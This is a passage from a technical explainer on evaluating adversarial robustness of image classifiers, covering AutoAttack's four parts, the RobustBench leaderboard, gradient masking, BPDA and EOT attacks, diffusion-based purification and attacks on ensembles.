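$$\mathrm{CW} = \max_{t \ne y} \,(z_t - z_y).$$

MultiTargeted, an attack by Gowal and colleagues, drops the maximum over wrong classes. It runs once for each wrong class $t$, maximising $z_t - z_y$. CIFAR-10 therefore needs nine runs, which take nine times as much computation as a single untargeted attack with the same number of steps per run.

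AutoAttack uses the same idea, so MultiTargeted adds little to it. RobustBench lists eleven CIFAR-10 networks whose developers ran both attacks. Adding MultiTargeted lowered their accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points, or one to thirteen test images.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that an evaluator would have nothing to tune. It combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Croce and colleagues run the attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed.

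The first part is APGD with cross-entropy, in a single run of 100 steps towards any wrong class. The second is targeted APGD, with 100 steps for each of nine target classes $t$ and a modified DLR loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2} .$$

The new denominator keeps the loss from becoming constant when the target is the class with the third-highest score, and multiplying all the scores by a common factor still leaves the loss unchanged. On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class. On datasets with more classes, AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.

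The third part, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), searches for the smallest change that alters the label, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed budget. FAB approximates the boundary between the true class and a target class by a flat surface, moves towards that surface and repeats from the new point. For a linear classifier, the first approximation is exact. The three-input classifier from the worked example had a margin of 0.05 and absolute weights that add up to 3.5, so the smallest change per input that alters the label is 0.05/3.5, or about 3.6/255. This is below 8/255, so the attack succeeds. AutoAttack runs FAB for 100 steps against each of nine target classes.

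Square, the last attack in AutoAttack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image, checks the model's new scores, and keeps a change only if it brings the image closer to being misclassified. AutoAttack runs it once, with a limit of 5,000 queries. Random search is slower than following a gradient, but it still works when the gradient is zero or misleading.

Croce and Hein report how each part performed by itself on 49 published models without random components:

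| Part | Models with a lower accuracy than published | Largest gap to the strongest part on any one model |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 21 | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD | 45 | under 12 points |
| FAB | 39 | 59 points |
| Square | 17 | 70 points |

Targeted APGD accounts for most of the combined attack's success, and it is the only one of the four attacks that never fails severely. The others still contribute because they succeed on different images. For the network from *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019), FAB was the strongest single attack and reduced accuracy to 31.19%, while all four together reduced it to 29.35%. The combination found mistakes on 184 images that FAB had missed.

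### The re-evaluation of published defences

In 2020 Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers, nearly all from recent conferences. Of the 49 models without random components, 48 had a lower accuracy than their papers had reported. Thirteen fell by more than 10 points, and eight of those by more than 30. The other model scored 0.03 points higher than published, and its developers had used an attack that needs much more computation, PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. All nine results for randomised defences also fell, seven by more than 10 points.

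Apart from the exception, the 25 CIFAR-10 models they tested at exactly 8/255 form two separate groups. In the first, accuracy fell by between 0.27 and 5.74 points for 15 models. Most of these had sound adversarial training, but their developers had tested them with somewhat weak attacks. For the other nine, accuracy fell by between 11.52 and 39.97 points, so the published figure was a poor measure of the model's robustness. The median drop was 4.04 points. Some papers had used only part of the test set, so the choice of images may account for a small part of some differences.

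The corrections also changed the ranking. *Adversarial Interpolation Training* (2019) had reported 68.7%, the highest figure among the 25. AutoAttack reduced that to 36.45%, below the 44.04% for Mądry's network. The accuracy of a network from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) fell only from 62.5% to 59.53%, which put it in first place.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Its default settings gave lower accuracy than almost every published evaluation, without being tuned to each model. A high score under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness, especially if the attack used only cross-entropy.

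### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test of their leaderboard, and they rerun it themselves on submitted models. A new entry needs a public paper and, with temporary exceptions, the model's weights. Since one fixed test can't handle every kind of defence, they also place three restrictions on the models:

- **The gradients with respect to the input must in general be non-zero.** A model that rounds its inputs to a few levels, for example, gives gradient attacks no direction to follow, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker.
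- **The same input must always produce the same output.** Random components make gradient estimates noisy. They also complicate the definition of adversarial accuracy, since the prediction may change from one run to the next.
- **Computing a prediction must not involve an optimisation loop.** Backpropagation through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

According to Croce and colleagues, defences that break these rules often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They concede that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and intend to lift them once there are reliable standard tests for such models.

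AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for models the leaderboard admits. The software prints a warning if Square, which doesn't use gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks, because it should rarely find adversarial examples that they missed. The leaderboard ranks models by its "best known" column, which lists the lowest accuracy from any accepted evaluation, including attacks adapted to a particular model.

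In April 2026, RobustBench ranked the network from the scaling-law study first, with 73.71% in both columns. *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies the same network, was second. It scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an adapted attack lowered this to 73.10%. The next three entries scored between 70.69% and 71.59%. The package documentation by Croce and colleagues still listed the scaling-law network first in May 2026.

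The best figure has risen by about seven points since 2021, when it was 66.56%. None of the 99 entries in the April list comes from a paper published after 2024. The leaderboard includes only what its maintainers have checked, so newer papers may claim higher figures.

### Shortened evaluations in 2026

The full AutoAttack takes a lot of computation on large networks. An image that the network still classifies correctly at the end has gone through 1,000 steps of APGD, 900 of FAB and 5,000 queries by Square. Researchers with little computing power still cut the test down.

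Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, had a single graphics card. The evaluation used a fixed quarter of the test images, reduced the number of steps from 100 to 40 and left out FAB. Wang estimates that this raises the results by about 0.5 points over the leaderboard. The actual differences vary between the four CIFAR-10 networks that Wang re-evaluated:

| Network | Wang's evaluation | RobustBench |
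|---|---|---|
| Scaling-law study | 74.1% | 73.71% |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | 71.3% | 70.69% |
| *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* | 67.7% | 67.73% |
| *LAS-AT* | 58.0% | 57.61% |

The weaker attack can only raise these figures, but the choice of images can raise or lower them. For a random 2,500 of the 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 74%, the standard error relative to the full test set is about 0.8 points. Every difference in the table is smaller than that, so we can't tell from the table how much the shorter attack contributed.

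Very small samples can hide the effect of a weak attack. When Croce and colleagues tested a network on 50 images, its accuracy was 58% under simple PGD and 52% under two of AutoAttack's four parts. Its accuracy on the full test set under the complete suite is 59.53%. The weaker tests gave lower figures because the 50 images happened to be harder than average, and the standard error with so few images is about 7 points. An attack result is a strict upper bound on robust accuracy only for the images attacked.

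Wang's main result is that a new final layer raises the scaling-law network's accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% in this evaluation. Wang argues that the shortcuts don't affect such comparisons, because all models undergo the same test. Testing both networks on the same images does remove much of the sampling error. But the new layer makes gradient attacks harder, as Wang acknowledges, which is why the evaluation also attacks it through smoother substitute models and with Square. Forty steps may be nearly enough for the original network but fall further short for the modified one, and part of the 2.3-point gain would then come from the weaker attack. Comparing the 76.4% with the leaderboard's 73.71% would add another 0.4 points to the apparent gain, only because the tests differ.

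## What is gradient masking, and how does it inflate the result?

Gradient masking occurs when a classifier's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples that exist. PGD relies on those gradients, so it fails on images where a better search would find an adversarial example, and this inflates the measured accuracy. Gomes (2022) explains in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* that a truly robust network has its decision boundary further from the image. In a masked network, the boundary is still close, but the gradient doesn't point towards it.

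Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a model isn't safer just because it is harder to attack. If finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds for one model and one second for another, they write, the first is no more robust. The extra effort is also often small, because an attacker who knows what causes the masking can usually work around it.

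### How gradients become useless

Athalye and colleagues describe three kinds of masking that follow from a defence's design. They call these obfuscated gradients.

Shattered gradients come from parts of a model that are not differentiable or are numerically unstable. Rounding the pixel values to a few levels, for example, makes the slope zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, has the same problem because it replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000.

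Stochastic gradients occur when part of the model is random, such as a layer that resizes the image by a random amount. Each gradient is then computed on one random version of the model, while the next prediction uses another.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, often loops that feed their output back in as input. Backpropagation multiplies together the slopes of all the steps. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, it shrinks to about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ of its original size. If each step multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about $4 \times 10^{17}$.

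A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, without any such part. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for several CIFAR-10 networks. In an undefended network the loss rose quickly and stayed high, and in a robust one it rose slowly. In masked networks it rose sharply close to the image and then fell, so a large step along the gradient landed where the loss was low. One network trained on FGSM images had 73% accuracy under FGSM but 0% under 25-step PGD.

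PGD succeeds on that network because it recomputes the gradient after every small step. On a more jagged loss surface, PGD gets stuck too. For the network from *Adversarial Interpolation Training*, Gomes measured 73.5% accuracy under PGD and 39% under AutoAttack. All of these accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 images. Even with a sample that small, the 34.5-point gap is far larger than the sampling error.

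### A saturation example

Large logits alone masked the gradients in the network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, and the same can happen to any classifier. Suppose a classifier gives the true class a logit 10 higher than that of the next-highest class $r$, and the other classes have much lower logits. Multiplying all logits by 12 raises this margin to 120 but changes no prediction, so the true adversarial accuracy stays the same.

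The probabilities sum to one, so $p_y - 1$ equals minus the sum of the other probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss can therefore be written as

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y).$$

With one close rival, an original margin of $m$ and a scaling factor of $k$, this is approximately

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} \approx k\, e^{-km}\, (\nabla_x z_r - \nabla_x z_y),$$

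where $z_r$ and $z_y$ are the logits before scaling. The factor in front is positive, so in exact arithmetic PGD would take the same full step before and after the scaling, however tiny the gradient. In the usual 32-bit format, however, the smallest positive number is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, and anything much smaller becomes zero.

| Factor | Margin | Rival's true probability | Gradient as computed in 32 bits |
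|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | correct direction |
| 2 | 20 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | non-zero, but without the true class's part |
| 12 | 120 | $7.7 \times 10^{-53}$ | exactly zero |

The middle row shows an intermediate stage. Near 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so the computer rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1, and $p_y - 1$ becomes zero. The gradient, computed the usual way, then contains only the rival's part. PGD still changes the image to raise the rival's logit, but no longer to lower the true class's logit.

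At a factor of 12, the rival's part disappears too, and PGD stays at its starting point no matter how many steps it runs. If that point is chosen at random within the budget, the attack only adds random noise, and the measured accuracy will usually be close to the clean accuracy.

Switching to the CW margin loss fixes the attack, because its gradient contains no exponentials that could round to zero. Dividing the logits by 12 before computing the cross-entropy works equally well. Using 64-bit numbers would also work, since they can represent probabilities down to about $5 \times 10^{-324}$ and so handle margins up to about 745, but scaling the logits by a factor of 100 would make this fix fail too. None of these fixes helps if the gradient becomes zero inside the network, before it reaches the input.

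### BPDA for parts without useful gradients

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases. Many defences first clean the image with a function $g$ and then pass the result to an ordinary classifier $f$. The cleaned image should look much like the original, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can act as if the slope of $g$ were 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x) \Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})} .$$

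To compute this, the attacker runs the image $\hat{x}$ through the complete defence, including $g$, and skips $g$ only on the backward pass. More generally, BPDA replaces any layer that lacks useful gradients with a similar smooth function, but only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function on both passes, the attack became much weaker or failed entirely.

The three-input classifier from the worked example can illustrate this. Its score was $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 0.85$, with a margin of 0.05 at the input (0.50, 0.40, 0.60). Now let a defence round each input to the nearest multiple of 0.02 before computing the score. The exact gradient is zero, so PGD from this input never moves. BPDA ignores the rounding on the way back and obtains the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, which give the same steps of 2/255 as before:

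| Step | Input | After rounding | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.500, 0.400, 0.600) | (0.50, 0.40, 0.60) | 0.05 |
| 1 | (0.492, 0.408, 0.592) | (0.50, 0.40, 0.60) | 0.05 |
| 2 | (0.484, 0.416, 0.584) | (0.48, 0.42, 0.58) | −0.02 |

The first step has no visible effect because the rounding undoes it. The second step moves all three inputs past a rounding threshold and flips the label. In a real network, the approximate gradients are sometimes wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

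Against thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. If $k/l$ is the threshold for position $k$ in an encoding with $l$ levels, the ramp is

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\; 0),\; 1\big).$$

Thermometer encoding's developers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the defence used alone, with a perturbation budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 0% at the same budget and to 1% at half the budget.

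### Averaging over random draws

For models with random parts, the standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). If $t$ is one random transformation from a distribution $T$, the attacker works with the average output over all of them. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker estimates from $k$ draws:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_j(x)) .$$

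Averaging matters because PGD uses only the sign of each slope. Suppose the slope for one pixel value is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A single draw gives the wrong sign 31% of the time. An average over ten draws has a standard deviation of about 0.63 and gives the wrong sign about 6% of the time, but it takes ten times as much computation per step.

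Stochastic activation pruning, which switches off randomly chosen units in each layer, is an example from CIFAR-10. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at every step and reduced accuracy to 0% with a budget of 0.031. They also had to fix a division by numbers close to zero, which made the gradients explode. Another defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs. Its developers had considered attacking many random patterns at once but dismissed this as computationally impossible. An attack using EOT did this and lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

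Averaging gradients over random draws can also weaken an attack. According to *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), gradients from different draws may conflict, making their average a poor direction. The paper's attack concentrates on the vulnerable draws instead of treating all of them equally.

For defences that contain an optimisation loop $g$, Athalye and colleagues also propose a change of variables. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only images that $g$ leaves unchanged, so $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker then searches over $z$ using the gradient of $f(h(z))$, which doesn't require differentiating through the loop.

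### Transfer attacks

A transfer attack avoids the gradients of the defended model altogether. The attacker picks a substitute model $s$ with useful gradients, finds a harmful change for it, and tries the result on the target $f$:

$$\delta^{*} \approx \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_s(x + \delta,\, y), \qquad \text{success if } \arg\max_c f_c(x + \delta^{*}) \ne y .$$

Here $L_s$ is the loss of the substitute. The result is a valid upper bound on the target's adversarial accuracy, because the final check uses the target itself. The method works when the two models make similar mistakes, so the best substitute is often the same network without the part that masks the gradients. A transfer attack crafted on a very different substitute may fail even if the target is not robust.

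Thermometer encoding again provides an example. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its developers' own white-box attack. Adversarial images made using an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced this to 67%. A white-box attacker could have used those images too, so the 80% was inflated. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 30%, below the 47% they measured for Mądry's adversarial training without the encoding. They attribute this to training with the developers' weaker attack, which prepared the network only for that attack.

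### The defences of 2018

These results come from Athalye and colleagues' systematic check of nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They chose papers that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, including one on detecting adversarial examples, whose authors hadn't intended their method as a defence. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly.

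BPDA only partly defeated Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the most similar one that a generative model can produce. It fooled the defense on 45% of MNIST digits. PixelDefend moves an image back towards images that are more probable under a generative model. Attacking it with BPDA avoided a very long chain of gradients and reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 9%. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

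The two papers without masked gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't lower their claims.

A defence can also be poorly evaluated without masking its gradients. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) tested two further defences on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255 and reduced both to 0% accuracy. One of them, Pixel Deflection, replaces random pixels with their neighbours, and breaking it required BPDA. The other puts an ordinary, differentiable denoising network in front of the classifier, and plain PGD through both networks was enough to break it. Its developers had assumed that the attacker wouldn't know about the denoiser.

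### What AutoAttack still misses

AutoAttack doesn't adapt to the model, so masking can still inflate its results. In April 2026, RobustBench still listed defences for which other attacks had found much lower accuracies:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | Attack behind the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the scaling-law network | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse on a second network | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with BPDA |
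| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | AutoAttack plus transferred APGD images |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | APGD and 30 restarts of Square |

MeanSparse is the clearest case of a small flat region causing trouble. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, take a finished network and insert an operator before its activation functions. For a feature $a$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training images, the operator computes

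$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma, \\ a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them. The output is therefore held constant for values near the mean, which makes the gradient there zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients, but offer two arguments that the gain is still real.

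First, accuracy under Square also rose, from 57.37% to 60.30% on a small network with $\alpha = 0.2$. But Square was a weak attack on both versions, leaving accuracy 8 to 10 points higher than APGD did, so this result is weak evidence about the images that only a stronger attack can break. Second, an adaptive attack penalised changes to features inside the flat band, since the operator would erase them. It reduced the small network's accuracy from 53.89% under ordinary PGD to 53.56%, still above the 51.56% of the unmodified network.

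That adaptive attack failed because it addressed the wrong weakness. It avoids the flat bands but gets no gradient through them. BPDA can pass a gradient through, and on the large networks it removed the whole gain. The scaling-law network scores 73.71% without MeanSparse and 73.10% with it. The second network scores 71.07% without it and 68.94% with it. All four figures are upper bounds, so they don't prove that MeanSparse lowers robustness, but no evidence remains that it raises it.

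*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2021) adds a block to an existing network. The block passes the network's features through a differential equation that pulls them towards stable points, so a slightly altered image should end at the same point as the original. This probably also explains the masking, because the gradient is close to zero if nearby inputs all lead to almost the same output. The adversarial images that lowered the defence's accuracy to 64.20% came from the underlying network, which scores 66.56% without the block. Transferring them caused mistakes on 708 test images that all four parts of AutoAttack had missed.

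The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which activations are kept, so the output jumps and the loss surface is jagged. A single run of Square may therefore miss an adversarial example. Repeating it 30 times, together with one run of APGD, cut the remaining accuracy by more than half. RobustBench also mentions an adaptive evaluation that left only 0.16% accuracy on a different network with this defence.

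Ensembles can mask gradients in the same ways, through the rule that combines their members.

### Masking that appears during training

None of the defences in the table is ordinary adversarial training, but that can produce masking as well. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, studied TRADES, one of its most widely used forms. TRADES minimises

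$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the predictions for the original and the attacked image differ. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of this second term.

Most of their experiments use CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, at 8/255. They trained the same network several times with identical settings and different random numbers. Two of the runs compare as follows:

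| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Masked | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Under PGD, the masked network scores more than four points higher than the regular one, but under AutoAttack its accuracy is about half as high. Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square. This happened in all ten runs with $\beta = 1$, seven of ten with $\beta = 3$, and none with $\beta = 6$. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made masking more frequent.

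They attribute this to the network learning to defeat the attack used in training. In some epochs, it classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones, as happens with label leaking in FGSM training. Choosing among checkpoints makes the problem worse, because masking raises accuracy under PGD, and Li and colleagues, like many others, kept the checkpoint where that accuracy was highest.

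On CIFAR-10 the effect was much rarer. One of six runs with $\beta = 1$ was masked, and none of the twelve runs with $\beta = 3$ or 6 were. Masking can therefore occur even with a standard training method and a fixed recipe, but this is no reason to distrust every TRADES result on CIFAR-10.

Some masked runs recovered on their own after a difficult batch caused a large weight update. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the first ten batches of an epoch whenever a warning measure exceeded a threshold. This raised the affected runs' mean accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% of regular runs.

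### Wrong gradients in diffusion-based purification

Diffusion-based purification combines several sources of masking. The defence adds noise to the input, removes it over many steps with a diffusion model (a network trained to denoise images), and passes the cleaned image to a classifier. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against such defences to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and strong randomness.

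DiffPure, a well-known version, takes 100 denoising steps on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Ordinary backpropagation must store the intermediate results of every step, which needs more memory than DiffPure's developers had, so they approximated the gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation backwards. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) instead used steps five times as large during the attack, so that exact backpropagation through this shorter process fitted into memory. Gradient checkpointing gives the gradient of the full process by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the others, which takes longer. *ADBM* (2024) describes the adjoint version as a flawed attack and the later tests as insufficient, partly because the shorter process still doesn't provide the full gradient.

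Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, identify two reasons for the high published figures. One is inaccurate gradients. The other is that evaluators purified each adversarial image only once. Since the noise differs every time, an attacker who may submit the same image again gets further chances. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

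$$1 - (1-q)^n .$$

For $q = 0.1$ and ten attempts this is about 65%. *DiffBreak* concludes that the defence collapses once an evaluation accounts for the randomness and for repeated submission. These corrections are separate, because accurate gradients make each attempt stronger, while repeated submission changes what the attacker is allowed to do. Figures measured with and without repeated submission are therefore not comparable.

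Evaluators have since adopted exact gradients. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on images of web pages, using an attack that backpropagates through every denoising step, averages over noise draws, and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. But the attack had not always converged. When the evaluators continued it to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a run of APGD, one purifier's accuracy fell by another 2.5 points and a second purifier's fell by another 15 points.

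## Why is an ensemble harder to attack correctly than a single model?

An attack fools a single classifier as soon as one wrong class overtakes the true one, but to fool an ensemble, one altered image must change enough of the members' outputs to change the combined prediction. Researchers hope that members with different weaknesses will protect each other. *Learning from Peers* (2025) trains ensembles on attacked images, with the expectation that members will have complementary strengths, so that no perturbation can precisely target all their weaknesses.

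PGD can also fail on an ensemble that isn't robust, because the attack follows the gradient of the combined prediction, and the combination rule may cancel, shrink or block the members' gradients.

An ensemble is harder to attack than a single model even when its members are linear. For one linear classifier with two classes, a single sign step finds the best perturbation. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) proves that, for many such classifiers with weights, deciding whether a small perturbation can fool members with a given total weight is NP-complete. With ten classes, three members can produce 1,000 combinations of labels and eight members 100 million, and each combination may occur in a different region around the image. An exact search is feasible for a few linear members, but not for deep networks.

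### Transfer between members

Adversarial images often transfer from one network to another. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well but change when the image is altered slightly. Networks trained separately on the same dataset tend to learn similar ones, so their weaknesses overlap.

*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) measured transfer in ensembles whose members each trained on a different transformation of the images, such as a flip or a rotation. On average, 59.71% of the adversarial images that PGD found for one member also fooled another. Attacking just one member reduced the ensemble's accuracy to an average of 32.64%.

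Training networks by different methods reduces the overlap between their adversarial perturbations but doesn't remove it. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) compared the perturbations that the same PGD attack found for pairs of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Their average cosine similarity was 0.485 for two TRADES networks and 0.20 for a TRADES network paired with one trained by Mądry's method. For comparison, two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

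Even members with perpendicular gradients share some weaknesses. Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, treat the members as linear near the image and calculate what share of all directions lowers every member's confidence in the true class. For two members whose gradients form an angle $\theta$, the share is

$$\frac{\pi - \theta}{2\pi} .$$

The share of directions that raise both members' losses is a half for identical gradients, a quarter for perpendicular ones, and zero only for exactly opposite ones. For $M$ unrelated members, the share that raises every loss is about $1/2^M$, or one direction in 256 for eight members. That would protect against random noise, but an attacker can compute a suitable direction by adding up the gradients.

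A shared attack direction is less effective against each member than a direction chosen for that member alone. If the members' gradients are independent and normally distributed, a sign step along the sum of $M$ gradients lowers each member's margin $1/\sqrt{M}$ times as fast as a step against that member alone, which is 58% as fast for three members and 35% for eight. Diverse members can therefore add some real robustness, and the evaluation has to distinguish it from robustness that appears only because the attack failed.

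### Combination rules and their gradients

Let $z^{(i)}_c$ be the logit and $p^{(i)}_c$ the probability that member $i$ gives class $c$. Four common rules compute the ensemble's score for each class as follows:

$$\text{mean of logits: } \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} z^{(i)}_c, \qquad \text{mean of probabilities: } \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} p^{(i)}_c,$$

$$\text{majority vote: } \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_j z^{(i)}_j = c\Big], \qquad \text{median: } \operatorname{median}_i \; z^{(i)}_c .$$

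The ensemble predicts the class with the highest combined score. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) uses one formula for averaging logits, averaging probabilities and voting. The formula applies a function to each member's logits and then averages the results. The function leaves the logits unchanged to average them, applies softmax to average probabilities, or, for voting, replaces the logits with a one for the member's top class and zeros elsewhere. The median is an order statistic, which is a value chosen by its rank. CrossMax, the rule in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, also uses an order statistic.

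To change the prediction, the attacker has to reduce the true class's lead over some rival class $r$. The gradient of this lead depends on the rule:

| Rule | Gradient of the lead | Members that contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of logits | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \nabla_x (z^{(i)}_y - z^{(i)}_r)$ | All, with equal weight |
| Mean of probabilities | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \nabla_x (p^{(i)}_y - p^{(i)}_r)$ | Mainly the undecided ones |
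| Majority vote | 0 almost everywhere | None |
| Median of logits | $\nabla_x z^{(a)}_y - \nabla_x z^{(b)}_r$ | At most two |

Averaging logits gives each member equal weight, but the members' gradients may still differ in size. Multiplying one member's logits by ten leaves its predicted classes unchanged but makes its contribution to the ensemble's score and gradient ten times as large. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) recommends averaged logits for attacking several models at once because they preserve more detail about the members' outputs than averaged probabilities do.

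A vote count changes only in jumps. Like rounding, it has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

In the table, $a$ and $b$ are the members whose logits are the medians for the two classes. The gradient doesn't depend on the other members. Suppose five members classify an image into one of two classes with margins of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 5 and 6, and the ensemble uses the median margin. The attack first lowers the margin of 1.2. Once that drops below 1.1, another member supplies the median and the gradient changes abruptly. Three margins have to end up below zero, but each step uses only one member's gradient and may raise the other margins.

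### Why averaged probabilities misdirect PGD

With averaged probabilities the problem is subtler, since the gradient exists and may look normal. Take two classes, and let $p_i$ be the probability that member $i$ gives the true class. If $m_i$ is the true class's logit minus the other class's logit, then

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m_i}}, \qquad \frac{dp_i}{dm_i} = p_i(1 - p_i).$$

The ensemble's probability for the true class is the mean $P = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i$. By the chain rule, the gradient of its cross-entropy loss is

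$$\nabla_x(-\ln P) = -\frac{1}{P M}\sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)\, \nabla_x m_i .$$

Member $i$'s weight is therefore proportional to $p_i(1 - p_i)$, which is greatest at $p_i = 0.5$ and approaches zero when the member is very confident, whether right or wrong.

Suppose three members assign probabilities of 0.999, 0.995 and 0.01 to the true class. The third misclassifies the image, but the mean is 0.668, so the ensemble still classifies it correctly.

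| Member | $p_i$ | $p_i(1-p_i)$ | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.000999 | 6.3% |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.004975 | 31.3% |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.009900 | 62.4% |

About 62% of the attack's effort goes to member 3, which is already wrong. Lowering its probability to zero would only reduce the mean from 0.668 to 0.665. The attacker could instead change the prediction by lowering member 2's probability to just under 0.491 and leaving the others unchanged.

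The sign step can make this imbalance worse. If the three margins have slopes of equal size at some pixel value, member 3's slope outweighs the other two combined and determines the sign. PGD then takes the same step it would take against member 3 alone. If the members' slopes are unrelated, this step raises member 2's margin about as often as it lowers it.

The imbalance corrects itself if the attack can push member 3's probability below about 0.006, because member 3 then has less weight than the other two combined. But if members 1 and 2 each give the true class a probability of 0.999999, member 3 starts with 99.98% of the weight. Its probability would have to fall to about 0.000002 before the other two could outweigh it. This would require lowering its logit margin from −4.6 to −13.1, and the attack may run out of budget or steps first.

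### Objectives that reach the members still correct

An attacker doesn't have to use the ensemble's own loss. The choice of objective changes how the effort is divided in the example:

| Objective | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cross-entropy of the mean probability | 6.3% | 31.3% | 62.4% |
| Lower the mean logit margin | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Raise the sum of the members' cross-entropies | 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
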